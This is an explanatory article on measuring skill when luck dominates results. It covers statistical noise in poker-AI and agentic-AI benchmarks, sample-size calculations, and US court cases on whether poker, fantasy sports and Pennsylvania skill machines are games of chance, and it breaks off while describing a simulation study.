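# Measuring AI skill when luck dominates results

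## Why can a better player or model finish behind a worse one?

The results used to rank poker players, traders, forecasters and AI models mix ability with chance, and over a short record chance can matter more. Statisticians therefore estimate how large a gap chance alone could produce, then check whether the observed gap is larger. Builders of poker programs have relied on such methods for about two decades. AI evaluators now need them too, because an AI agent that attempts the same long task twice may succeed once and fail once.

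Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, tested Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, against professionals who had each won at least $1 million at the game. Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and lost chips. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, put the raw loss at 7 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), the usual measure of a win rate. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Brown and Sandholm scored the match with AIVAT, a method that estimates how much the cards and the program's own random choices contributed to the result and subtracts it. The corrected result was a gain of about 4.8 bb/100, and they concluded that Pluribus was stronger than the humans. In a second experiment, one human at a time played against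 five copies of Pluribus, and the corrected score again favoured the program, by 3.3 bb/100.

### The basic terms

Skill here means the average result a player or model would get over very many trials in a stated setting against stated opponents. A trial is one independent run of a task, such as a hand, a game or an attempt at a coding problem. Luck is the part of a result that would not recur if someone repeated the trial.

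This is a wider notion of luck than "whatever lies outside the player's control". Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, a statistical study of luck in games, argue for the wider one on the grounds that the narrow definition would put Rock Paper Scissors beside chess as a game with no luck at all. A chess player who spots a clever move today and would miss it tomorrow has also been lucky, in this sense. (Courts deciding whether poker is gambling have drawn the line in other ways.)

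The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely single results spread around their average. The standard error measures how widely the average of n results would spread across repeats of the whole test. It equals σ/√n, so running 100 times as many trials makes the standard error only 10 times smaller.

Pluribus's raw result over 10,000 hands had a standard error of 8.8 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). Those hands make 100 blocks of 100, so the standard deviation of a single block was about 8.8 × √100 = 88 big blinds. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts the win rate of strong professionals at around 5 bb/100. Over one block, the typical swing from luck is nearly eighteen times that edge.

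A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. For an average of many trials, it extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The 1.96 comes from the normal curve, and a handful of pass-or-fail attempts needs a different interval. Pluribus's raw score gives an interval from −24 to +10 bb/100, which is compatible with anything from heavy losses to winning at twice a professional's rate. The corrected score gives −0.1 to +9.7, which still just includes zero. Brown and Sandholm's claim of significance at the 95% level uses a one-tailed test, which looks only for evidence that the program was winning and is therefore easier to pass. The case for Pluribus is decent, but it depends partly on the second experiment.

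Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. All of these quantities assume independent trials. Brown and Sandholm treated each hand as independent but acknowledged that humans may adjust their strategy during a match.

### Where the luck comes from

Luck in poker comes as much from the opponent's choices as from the cards. Provost and colleagues had language models play 5,000 hands each of two-player hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program far stronger than any of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, finished ahead by 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), but its luck-adjusted score was a loss of 17.8. In the paper's breakdown of the 46.9 bb/100 difference, 9.6 came from the cards dealt to the model and to the table, 13.8 from the opponent's random choices of action, since strong players deliberately vary what they do with the same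 hand, and 23.5 from which of its possible hands the opponent happened to hold.

Opponents add luck in a second way, because a player may happen to face stronger or weaker ones. Gilbert and Wells call this matchmaking luck. The organisers of the Pluribus match drew each day's five professionals from a pool of thirteen, and a different draw could have given Pluribus easier or harder opponents. A trader has no fixed opponent, but prices and other traders' behaviour add luck to the trader's results, as cards and opponents do in poker.

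An AI agent's environment includes the computers it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes one Claude model taking Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of coding tasks, under six allowances of computing resources. The model scored 6 percentage points higher under the most generous allowance than under the strictest. Part of the gap arose because the system killed runs that briefly exceeded their memory limit.

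A model's random sampling would make its results vary even if everything else stayed fixed. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each, under a dozen configurations, on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help, because the software that runs the models introduces small numerical differences. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the early differences grew into different strategies.

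These are averages over 500 tasks. Scores on a single long task can vary far more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. A Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three of its runs, which looks more like a consistent lack of ability than bad luck, though three runs is a small sample.

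Scoring the finished work adds noise. Many evaluations use a language model as the judge, and the judge also samples randomly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 44.7% of the variance in such a judge's scores was noise within the same question, while the other 55.3% reflected differences between questions.

More trials remove only some of the reasons a better model can finish behind a worse one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between noise from a model answering the same question differently and noise from the choice of questions. Repeating the same questions averages out only the first kind, so an evaluator who cares about general ability also needs more questions. Some differences are not random, and repetition does not remove them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out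 that repeating a test with one scoring method never shows what another method would have given. Similarly, a strict memory limit will hold a model back on every run.

### How many trials a real edge needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a player's true average differs from zero. The standard sample-size formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of trials, σ is the standard deviation of one trial, and δ is the smallest edge the evaluator wants to detect. The 1.96 is the significance threshold, in standard errors. A player with no edge will land more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, in either direction, only 5% of the time. If the true edge were exactly at the threshold, half of all tests would miss it through bad luck. If it is 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, 80% of tests will detect it, which gives the test 80% power. The edge therefore has to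 equal 2.80 standard errors, or δ = 2.80 × σ/√n, and solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose a strong professional has a true win rate of 5 bb/100, which professionals consider sizable according to *DeepStack* (2017), the report on another poker program. Suppose also that σ is 90 big blinds per 100 hands, close to the Pluribus figure. After 10,000 hands, the standard error is 90/√100 = 9 bb/100, nearly twice the edge. The formula gives 7.84 × 90²/5² ≈ 2,540 blocks, or about 254,000 hands. That would take roughly 1,400 hours at the pace of the professionals who faced Pluribus, who played about 180 hands an hour with four tables running at once.

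Comparing two players takes more hands, because both averages are noisy. The variance of the difference is 2σ², so if two players are measured separately and their win rates differ by 5 bb/100, it takes about 508,000 hands from each to tell them apart. The table shows what happens with fewer hands when one player truly wins 5 bb/100 and a rival truly breaks even, with the same σ and number of hands for both.

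| Hands played by each | Standard error of each win rate (bb/100) | Chance the winning player shows a loss | Chance the winning player trails the rival | Power to detect the winning player's edge over zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.0 | 29% | 35% | 9% |
| 50,000 | 4.0 | 11% | 19% | 24% |
| 100,000 | 2.8 | 4% | 11% | 42% |
| 254,000 | 1.8 | 0.3% | 2% | 80% |

So after 10,000 hands the better player is behind about a third of the time. Provost and colleagues' results include such a reversal between two AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5.3, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 26.3 bb/100 in actual chips, slightly more than the 24.7 lost by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. After adjustment for luck, GPT-5.3 lost 16.0 and Gemini lost 39.2, a gap of 23 with a standard error of about 6.

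The number of hands needed depends heavily on σ, which varies with the format. In two-player no-limit hold'em with a big blind of 2 chips, *AIVAT* (2016), the paper that introduced the luck correction, found a standard deviation of 25.96 chips per hand, or about 130 big blinds per 100 hands. At that σ, the number of hands needed for the same 5 bb/100 edge rises from 254,000 to about 530,000.

The number of trials needed depends just as heavily on δ. Because δ is squared, halving the gap quadruples the number of trials, so an edge of 2.5 bb/100 needs about a million hands. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the full benchmark and a 1-point improvement about 36. The two-player version of the formula gives the same numbers if the standard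 deviation between runs is 1.5 points. These numbers cover only the randomness between runs on a fixed set of tasks. Wang gives an example that includes the randomness from the choice of questions. HumanEval, a coding test, has 164 questions, so a model that gets half right has a standard error of about 4 points. Two models scored separately must then differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant.

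### A non-significant difference is not a tie

In 2015 four leading professionals played 80,000 hands of two-player hold'em against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. They won by 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. The university's press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called this a "statistical tie" because the lead was not statistically significant. But Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, called it "a relatively decisive win for the humans" in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (2015), since the result was significant at the 90% level, though not at the 95% level.

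Ganzfried's reading is the better one. If the test was two-sided, those two facts imply a standard error of roughly 5 bb/100 and a 95% interval from just below zero to somewhere between 18 and 20. A true tie is barely inside that range. The midpoint is close to 10 bb/100, which Kim and Sandholm note is an immense win rate to poker players. The match therefore didn't rule out equal skill, but it gave no reason to think the two sides were equally skilled.

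The mistake is worse with small samples, because the evaluator should expect a non-significant result whether or not the player has an edge. In the worked example, 10,000 hands give a non-significant result 95% of the time for a player with no edge and 91% of the time for a player with an edge of 5 bb/100, so getting one barely helps the evaluator tell the two players apart. A significant result from so small a test is also misleading, because the observed win rate must exceed 17.6 bb/100 to be significant and will therefore overstate the true edge at least threefold.

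Showing that two players are about equally good requires a different test. The evaluator first chooses a difference in skill too small to matter, then runs enough trials for the whole confidence interval to fit within that margin. With a margin of 5 bb/100 either way, Claudico's match would have failed this test even if the final score had been level, because its interval extended about 10 bb/100 in each direction.

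### Skill depends on the setting and the opponents

Even a perfectly precise average describes performance only in a particular setting, against particular opponents. Gilbert and Wells point out that player A may usually beat B, who usually beats C, who usually beats A, in which case no single ranking is right. They also show that the share of luck in a game's results depends on who plays it. Among players of nearly equal ability, almost all the variation in results comes from luck, however difficult the game.

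A fixed opponent can also hide a player's weaknesses. GTO Wizard AI plays close to an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average, and it does not adapt to the other player. Provost and colleagues illustrate the problem with Rock Paper Scissors. Every strategy, including always choosing rock, breaks even against an opponent who picks each sign a third of the time, but anyone who noticed the habit would win every round. Their benchmark therefore detects moves that lose chips against near-perfect play, but not predictable habits that a more observant opponent would punish. They think current language models have many such habits.

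Seemingly minor technical settings can matter in the same way. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to fit a statistical model. Anthropic found that some AI models begin by installing a large set of standard software packages, which works under a generous memory limit but crashes under a tight one before the agent starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which works under either limit. The memory limit can therefore change which model scores higher, and running more trials at one limit won't show what happens at the other.

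## How have courts separated skill from chance?

In many American states, a game played for money is illegal gambling only if chance plays a large enough part in the result. Operators of poker rooms, fantasy sports sites and gaming machines have therefore used statistics to argue that their games depend on skill, and their opponents have disputed the analysis. Because the legal question is about the game rather than any one player, an expert can pool results from everyone who plays. This makes it much easier to show that skill matters than to show that a particular winner has it.

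### Three legal tests

*In re: Three Pennsylvania Skill Amusement Devices* (Wecht, 2026) recounts a common framework that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court set out in a 1983 case about electronic poker machines. Under it, gambling has three elements: a payment to play, a result determined by chance, and a reward. Most disputes are about whether chance determines the result, and states apply different standards to that question.

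Under the predominant factor test, a game is gambling if chance outweighs skill. *United States v. Dicristina* (Weinstein, 2012), a federal judge's ruling on poker, put the dividing line at fifty percent of the outcome. New York uses the stricter material element test. Its penal law covers any contest whose outcome depends "in a material degree" on chance, even if skill is also a factor, and New York courts have long held that poker qualifies. Under the any chance test, the strictest of the three, any element of chance is enough. Connecticut's statute comes close to this test, covering money risked on a gain that depends "in whole or in part" on chance.

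The tests can give opposite results for the same game and data. Only the predominant factor test requires measuring how much chance contributes. The any chance test, taken literally, would cover almost everything. Weinstein noted that even in elite golf a lucky bounce may save a shot or two. In 1983, the Pennsylvania court rejected the opposite extreme by overruling a lower court that had counted a machine as gambling only if its results were entirely due to chance.

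That court used no statistics. It reasoned that a knowledgeable player could improve the results on the poker machine but not determine them, because the machine dealt the cards at random and left out bluffing, raising and folding. DiCristina's case, nearly thirty years later, included statistical evidence.

### The dispute over 415 million hands

Federal prosecutors charged Lawrence DiCristina, who ran a poker club in New York, under the Illegal Gambling Business Act. The defence argued that the Act covered only games in which chance predominates. Its expert was Randal Heeb, an economist and statistician who also played in national poker tournaments. Judge Weinstein did not let the jury hear Heeb's testimony, and the jury convicted DiCristina. Weinstein then weighed the evidence himself and set the verdict aside.

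Heeb had records of 415 million hands of no-limit hold'em played on PokerStars between April 2010 and March 2011. His first analysis compared how different players did with the same starting hand, such as a king and a nine of different suits. He split the players into two halves by how well they had done with all their other hands. The better half also did better with the king and nine. Good luck with the other hands could not have caused that, because luck does not carry over to a new deal.

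For the second analysis, Heeb split the data at random into two parts. He used the first part to build a skill index, a formula that predicted a player's win rate from 240 statistics about how the player played. He then applied the index to the second part, where players with higher predicted skill won more. The split matters because a formula with 240 inputs can fit the luck in the data it was built on, and that fit disappears in fresh data.

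Heeb then compared the better half of players, by predicted skill, with the worse half. The better half were ahead 90% of the time after about 900 hands and 95% of the time after about 1,400. At the 30 hands an hour of a live game, 900 hands is three ten-hour days, the length of a typical World Series of Poker event. (Heeb called these percentages "confidence", but they are the chance of being ahead, which is different from the confidence level of a statistical test.)

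Nine hundred hands is far fewer than the roughly 254,000 needed to detect a professional's edge of 5 bb/100, mostly because of who is being compared. If one hand has a standard deviation of 9 big blinds, in line with the Pluribus match, Heeb's percentages imply that the two halves differed by roughly 55 bb/100. That is plausible for a website full of casual players, many of whom lose quickly. Telling apart two players who differ by only 5 bb/100 would take more than a hundred times as many hands.

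### What the government's expert answered

The econometrician David DeRosa testified for the government. He had no experience with poker and had not received Heeb's data, so he criticized Heeb's conclusions instead of offering his own analysis.

DeRosa argued that skill should be judged on a single hand. Golfers have to play all 18 holes, but a poker player can leave at any time, and on one hand the cards matter most. Under cross-examination, Heeb agreed that a seven and a two of different suits, perhaps the worst starting hand, beats a pair of aces about one time in eight, and that the winner can then leave with the money. He replied that each pitch in baseball is a skilled act, but nobody could prove from one pitch that baseball takes skill.

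The two experts were answering different questions. A better player has a higher average result on every hand, including the first, so Heeb was right that skill is present from the start, and playing more hands only makes it easier to detect. But a law about what determines the outcome is arguably about the result a customer goes home with, which is mostly luck over a short enough session. Weinstein sided with Heeb, partly because DiCristina's customers came back repeatedly.

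DeRosa's next objection was that most players lose. He read Heeb's chart as showing that perhaps 95% of players lose money, and that even players well above the median lost 15 to 45 big blinds per 100 hands. If nearly everyone should expect to lose, he argued, a profitable session must be mainly luck. Heeb answered that much of the loss comes from the rake, the operator's cut of each pot. In the $5/$10 game, 28% of players made a profit over the year, and 37% would have done so without the rake. Weinstein found the objection irrelevant, since most entrants in a chess tournament don't win a prize either. That seems right, because whether players profit depends on the fees and the opposition. Even in a game of pure skill, a high enough fee would make everyone but the champion lose money.

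DeRosa's best argument was a simulation. Heeb had shown a chart of the ten biggest winners and ten biggest losers over a year, with the winners' totals climbing almost continuously. DeRosa simulated 1,000 people who each tossed a fair coin 100,000 times, winning or losing one unit per toss, and plotted the top and bottom ten. The chart looked much the same. The arithmetic explains why. After 100,000 tosses the standard deviation of a player's total is √100,000, or about 316 units. Among 1,000 players, the tenth-best should finish about 2.3 standard deviations up, more than 700 units ahead. Anyone who picks the winners after the event will find people with records like that, even in a game with no skill. (The same problem affects contests that pick one AI model out of many.)

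Heeb conceded the point about the chart and ran the missing test. He identified winners and losers in one set of hands, then followed the same people through new hands. The poker winners generally kept winning and the losers kept losing, while the coin-tossers' past results did not predict their later ones. The government pointed to exceptions: one of the bottom ten went on to earn more than three of the top ten, and one of the top ten lost more than at least four of the bottom ten. These exceptions show that luck still had a large effect, but they do not undermine the finding that past poker results predicted later ones, which could not happen in a game of pure chance.

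Heeb had a weaker answer to one remaining objection. He had put players with too few hands to analyse into the lowest skill group, and DeRosa suggested that some were competent players who had lost early and quit, which would make the group look worse than it was. Heeb answered that in his experience such players are almost always weak, and that they had little effect on the results because he weighted them by hands played. The weighting helps, but he based his claim about these players' skill on experience rather than measurement.

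Weinstein also relied on a study of 103 million hands, three-quarters of which ended without a showdown, where players compare cards, because all but one player had folded. He took this as evidence that decisions determine results, but it is poor evidence of skill because players who folded at random would also end many hands this way. And, as the government noted, people usually fold because of the cards they hold.

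### Turning a win rate into a percentage of skill

To meet the fifty percent standard, Heeb needed a number for skill's share of the game. He imagined that some proportion of contests, PS, is decided by skill and the rest by chance. The better player wins every contest that skill decides and half of those that chance decides, so

P(win) = PS × 1 + (1 − PS) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 × PS

Solving for the skill share gives 2 × P(win) − 1. After 240 hands, about eight hours of live play, 76% of the better half of players were ahead, so the skill share is 2 × 0.76 − 1 = 0.52. Weinstein accepted this as proof that skill determines more than half of the outcome in as few as 240 hands.

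The calculation is correct, but the share is a win probability on a different scale, so it changes whenever the win probability does. The table applies the formula to several comparisons. The 135-hand row extends Heeb's figures to a shorter session, and the row for players whose win rates differ by 5 big blinds per 100 hands uses a standard deviation of 9 big blinds per hand.

| Who is compared | Hands | Chance the better side is ahead | Skill share |
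|---|---|---|---|
| Better half and worse half | 135 | about 70% | about 40% |
| Better half and worse half | 240 | 76% | 52% |
| Better half and worse half | 900 | 90% | 80% |
| Better half and worse half | 1,400 | 95% | 90% |
| Top 10% and bottom 30% | 240 | 88% | 76% |
| Two players 5 bb/100 apart | 240 | about 52% | about 5% |
| Two equally good players | any number | 50% | 0% |

The rules of poker are the same in every row of the table, and the last row would hold even for chess. A customer of DiCristina's club testified to usually playing four to five hours at a time, which is 120 to 150 hands. By Heeb's method, the share is below fifty percent for a session of that length and passes fifty percent only at around 220 hands. The same data would have supported the government if the analysis had used a different session length or compared different players.

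### The reversal

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed Weinstein's decision less than a year later, in *United States v. DiCristina* (2013), and restored the conviction based on the wording of the Act. The Act defines an illegal gambling business as one that breaks state law, involves at least five people, and either runs for more than thirty days or takes in $2,000 in a day. Weinstein had inferred from the Act's list of examples, such as slot machines and lotteries, that Congress meant games of chance. But the list begins with "includes but is not limited to", and the appeal judges did not read it as a definition. Both sides agreed that poker was gambling under New York law, so the conviction stood.

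The judges called the question of skill or chance "inapposite to this appeal" and did not rule on Heeb's analysis, so the case is not legal authority for or against it. They also noted that Weinstein's approach would have required an unpredictable, game-by-game inquiry.

### Testing a game from its results

Steven Levitt, Thomas Miles and Andrew Rosenfield proposed a more general method in a legal and economic analysis of Texas hold'em. They ask four questions that an analyst can answer from results, without modelling the rules of the game:

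1. Do players differ in their expected payoffs?
2. Do characteristics that an observer could record beforehand predict who does better?
3. Do a player's actions affect the payoff?
4. Do players who did well in one period do well in the next?

If all four answers are no, the game is pure chance. A yes to any of them means skill plays some part, which could be small or large.

*Luck and the Law* (Getty, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied three of the questions to daily fantasy sports, in which players assemble virtual teams of real athletes under a salary cap and score points based on how the athletes perform. It used data from two seasons of contests on FanDuel, one of the largest fantasy sites. The data were anonymous, so the paper could not test whether players' characteristics predicted their results.

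To compare expected payoffs, Getty and colleagues grouped players by how many entries they had submitted. They first had to deal with a problem DeRosa had raised, which is that players tend to quit after a run of losses. Win rates therefore dropped sharply in players' last five or so games, which would make infrequent players look worse than they are. After deleting everyone's last five games, Getty and colleagues found that the least active group won 48% of the time and the most active 61%.

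The deletion is a rough fix and can overcorrect. Suppose coin-tossers all quit after five losses in a row. On average they would toss 62 times and win 31. Deleting the final five losses would leave 31 wins in 57 tosses, or 54%, in a game with no skill. But five games hardly affect the record of a player with thousands of entries, so the result for the most active players seems reliable.

To test whether players' actions affect results, the researchers generated 100 random teams for each day, each spending at least 85% of the salary cap. Teams chosen by real players beat the random ones 68% of the time in hockey, 73% in baseball, 86% in football and 95% in basketball. Choosing athletes clearly matters, but a random team is a weak opponent, so these win rates are little help in judging contests between people who are all trying.

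### How R* works

Getty and colleagues devised a metric called R* to measure persistence. They split each player's season in two and plotted the player's win rate in the second half (Q) against the win rate in the first half (P). In a game of pure luck with many contests, all the points gather at (½, ½). In a game of pure skill, they spread out along the diagonal line where P equals Q, because each player's skill carries over from one half to the next.

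R* compares the spread along that diagonal with the spread across it. For each player,

S = (P + Q − 1)/√2 and T = (Q − P)/√2

S is large when a player did well or badly in both halves, and T is large when the two halves disagree. A is the average of S² over all players and B the average of T², with more weight on players whose records are less noisy. Then

R* = 1 − B/A

Luck contributes equally to A and B, while lasting differences between players contribute only to A. R* is therefore near 0 in a game of pure luck, where A and B are about equal, and near 1 when luck is negligible, because B is then near 0. The researchers rejected the ordinary correlation coefficient because it would also be high if the points fell along a line with some other slope, which would not indicate a stable level of skill.

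A simplified case shows what the number means. Suppose that everyone plays n contests, that players' true win probabilities average one half with variance V, and that none is far from one half. Then R* is approximately

R* ≈ 4nV / (4nV + 1)

R* is also the share of the variation in full-season records that comes from real differences between players. If true win probabilities have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, V is 0.0025, and R* is 0.17 for a season of 20 contests, 0.5 for 100 and 0.91 for 1,000. For any V above zero, R* approaches 1 as the season gets longer, so it depends on the number of contests in the same way as Heeb's percentage.

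The measure also depends on the mix of players, through V. Getty and colleagues observe that luck becomes relatively more important when beginners play in their own contests. A site that protected beginners from experts would therefore move its game towards gambling by this measure. They also note that if the site priced every athlete perfectly, players would have almost nothing left to decide, and the result would be pure luck.

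### What R* found

Fantasy basketball was the most skill-based of the four sports and fantasy hockey the closest to chance. R* passed one half when the researchers counted only players with at least about 5 games in basketball, 20 in baseball, 25 in football and 40 in hockey. Coin-tossing scored about zero, as it should. Mutual funds, judged on their returns relative to the market from 2005 to 2015, fell between earlier estimates of about 0 and about 0.5. Professional football scored surprisingly high for a sport with only 16 games a season, and Getty and colleagues could not explain why.

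They added a Bayesian check, which started from even odds that a game was pure luck or pure skill and updated on players' records. Given enough games per player, the probability of skill went to 1 in all four sports. This result is weaker than it sounds because the check allowed only those two extremes. It assumed that everyone wins half the time under pure luck and that every win rate is equally likely under pure skill. A record of 550 wins in 1,000 contests therefore favours pure skill by about six to one, even though luck clearly still affects the results of a player who wins 55% of the time.

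FanDuel supplied the data and part of the funding, and its business depended on the legal answer. The paper states that the company had no editorial control. Readers can inspect the calculations, and the persistence in the data is hard to dismiss. FanDuel's interest matters more for choices that the statistics don't settle, such as how many contests count as the game.

### Fantasy sports in Illinois and New York

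Colin Dew-Becker lost $100 to Andrew Wu in a head-to-head contest on FanDuel and sued to get it back under an Illinois law that lets people recover gambling losses. In *Dew-Becker v. Wu* (2020), the Illinois Supreme Court adopted the predominant factor test and ruled for Wu. The court cited the paper by Getty and colleagues as evidence that skill predominates in such contests.

The dissent objected that the studies were not in the record. This mattered because nobody in the Illinois case had a chance to challenge them. In DiCristina's case, an opposing expert had exposed the weakness of the winners' chart, and Heeb had to produce a better test. A critic in Illinois could have pointed out that R* describes a season of contests, while Dew-Becker and Wu were disputing a single contest. Even for fantasy basketball, the published results imply that real differences between players account for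 no more than about a sixth of the variation in a single contest. The court might still have ruled for Wu on the view that the law concerns the type of game, but it would have had to state that view explicitly.

New York eventually reached a similar result. In 2016 its legislature legalised fantasy contests and declared them games of skill. Opponents sued, arguing that the contests violated the state constitution's ban on most gambling. In *White v. Cuomo*, a trial court in 2018 and an appeals court in 2020 held that the contests were gambling, and the appeals court found that the outcome depended to a material degree on chance. The state's highest court reversed in 2022, by four votes to three, more because it used a different legal test than because the data had changed. The majority applied the older test of whether skill or chance is the dominating element, and it deferred to the legislature's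 research-backed finding that skill dominates.

### Chance's share of the variance

*Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (Cloud and Laber, 2020) shows how to calculate how much of the variation in results comes from the cards, and explains why this does not measure how lucky a game is. A statistician might hope to use the calculation to avoid choosing an arbitrary session length.

Let Y be a player's profit on a hand and C all the cards in the deal. The variance of Y splits exactly into two parts:

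Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | C]) + E[Var(Y | C)]

The first part, Var(E[Y | C]), is how much the average profit would differ from deal to deal if the same players played each possible deal many times. The second part is the variation that remains when the cards stay the same. Cloud and Laber applied this decomposition to about 150,000 hands played against the poker program DeepStack, using a neural network to estimate the average profit for each deal. The cards typically explained between 0% and 2% of the variance.

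Most of the 98% not assigned to chance in poker comes from players deliberately varying their actions and from how those actions combine with the cards, so it should not all be counted as skill. In Rock Paper Scissors, which has no cards or dice, the chance share is zero even when both players choose at random. Cloud and Laber also consider a version in which a randomising device replaces one of the players. If the other player picks each sign a third of the time, the average result is the same whatever the device produces. The chance share is therefore zero again, although from the player's point of view chance decides everything.

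The chance share measures how far the deal, on average, favours one side. Cloud and Laber conclude that a share above 50% would be enough to call a game predominantly chance, but that a low share does not show whether skill or chance predominates.

The cards explain about 1% of the variance in a single hand's profit, and skill explains even less. If players' true win rates have a standard deviation of 5 bb/100, differences in skill explain well under 0.01%. A legal test of which one predominates assumes that the two together account for the whole result, but over a single hand they account for only about 1% of the variance.

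### Pennsylvania's "skill games"

The most consequential recent ruling concerned the Pennsylvania Skill machine, which its makers designed around the predominant factor test. It looks like a slot machine. The player bets up to $4, the reels spin, and chance determines whether a winning line is possible. After a losing spin, the player may choose to play "Follow Me", a memory game with 25 rounds, each adding a step to a sequence of flashing dots. A player who completes it receives 105% of the bet.

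A trial court ruled in 2023 that the machine was a game of skill because a patient and skilful player could come out ahead on every play. It expressly declined to consider how people used the machine. According to the state, the memory feature, Follow Me, takes about twelve minutes to play and, on the largest bet, returns 20 cents more than the player staked, so a player with a perfect memory would earn about a dollar an hour. The state argued that the feature "isn't there for the players; it's there for the lawyers". The businesses in the case replied that the state had produced no adequate evidence of how people typically play.

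Heeb measured how much real players' results differed, while the trial court asked what an ideal player could achieve. If almost nobody finishes the memory game, almost all the variation in customers' results comes from the reels, whatever an ideal player could do. Records of how often players completed the game would have largely settled whether this was so.

In a 2024 order in *In re: Three Pennsylvania Skill Amusement Devices*, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania agreed to consider whether adding an almost entirely hidden "skill" element takes a slot machine outside the gambling law. *PA Supreme Court: Skill Games Are Unlawful* (2026) reports that the court ruled against the machines in June 2026 by four votes to two. Wecht's majority opinion relied on a 2017 law that expanded the definition of a slot machine to include "skill slot machines", in which skill predominates, and "hybrid slot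 machines", which combine skill and chance. Both kinds need a licence, so the proportion of skill no longer matters and the court did not have to measure it.

The decision affected an estimated 70,000 machines, according to the law firm Saiber's summary, *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Rules Skill Game Devices Are Slot Machines* (2026). The court gave the legislature 120 days to respond, until about 13 October. The Express' *Supreme Court denies request to extend deadline for skill games* (2026) reports that the court refused to let the machines keep running until February. The legislature did not act by the deadline (Caruso, *The Legislature Didn't Act on Skill Games by the Pa. Supreme Court's Deadline*, 2026).

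## How many hands of poker does it take to tell two players apart?

The number of hands needed depends on how far apart the players are and how certain the evaluator wants to be, so very different estimates can be compatible. Heeb's analysis for the DiCristina case concluded that skill outweighed luck within 240 hands, while a standard test of two players whose win rates differ by 5 big blinds per 100 hands needs about 508,000 hands from each.

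### A year of online poker

Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, studied a year of real-money no-limit hold'em at a large poker site. They bought records of 76.9 million hands from a company that collects them. With about six players at each table, this gave 456 million observations of one player in one hand, from more than 600,000 accounts at three levels of stakes. The median player appears in only 71 hands, and the busiest 1% account for 58.5% of the observations.

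The researchers added back the rake, which cost players 16 bb/100 on average, because it depends on the operator's prices rather than on the game. They then took the 36,570 players who played at least 1,000 hands from October 2009 to March 2010 and divided them into ten equal groups by win rate. They followed the 20,632 who played again between April and September. In a game of pure chance, all ten groups should do equally well in the second period.

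| Decile in first half-year | Win rate in first half-year (bb/100) | Win rate in second half-year (bb/100) | Second half-year, counting every player equally (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +32.7 | +5.1 | −23.0 |
| Third | +11.1 | +6.0 | −12.6 |
| Fifth | +4.1 | +4.5 | −13.7 |
| Eighth | −7.3 | +1.7 | −22.0 |
| Worst | −36.1 | −5.9 | −42.5 |

The middle two columns weight each player by hands played. With this weighting, the best group still beat the worst by 11 bb/100, far more than chance would produce over so many hands. But the gap in the first half-year was 69 bb/100, so most of that earlier gap was luck.

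The last column is negative throughout because people who lose early tend to stop. Players with fewer than 100 hands in the second period lost 79.9 bb/100 on average, and because all players are weighted equally, each of them counts as much as someone with 100,000 hands.

In the second period, the best decile did slightly worse than the third decile. Extreme win rates often belong to people who have played few hands or who play wildly, so ranking by win rate fills the top group with lucky players. Potter van Loon and colleagues therefore also ranked players by win rate divided by its standard error. A player who wins 40 bb/100 over 100,000 hands then ranks above one who wins 50 bb/100 over 1,000. With this ranking, and with results weighted by hands played, the ten groups finished the second period in the same order as the first.

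The results for individuals were much less orderly. The rank correlation between a player's positions in the two periods was only about 0.10, where 0 means the two orders are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Of the players in the best decile who played again, 13.6% finished in the best decile again and 12.3% finished in the worst; chance alone would put 10% in each. The second ranking improved these figures to 20.7% and 5.4%, but the correlation rose only to 0.13.

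The correlation of 0.10 mostly reflects short records rather than a negligible role for skill, since half of the returning players had no more than 717 hands in the second period. To show this, the researchers divided players into 100 equal groups by their first-period results and treated each group as one player, with about 2.1 million hands in the first period and 1 million in the second. First-period win rates then explained 66.7% of the variation in second-period win rates, compared with 2.2% for individuals.

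### What the 1,500-hand simulation compares

The study's best-known result is that skill dominates chance after about 1,500 hands. It comes from a simulation with four steps:

1. Rank the players with at least 1,000 hands in the first half-year by win rate divided by standard error, and keep the best 1% and the worst 1%.
2. Pool all the hands that the best 1% played in the second half-year, and do the same for the worst 1%.
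3. Draw h hands at random from each pool and see which set made more money.
4. Repeat this 25,000 times for each value of h.

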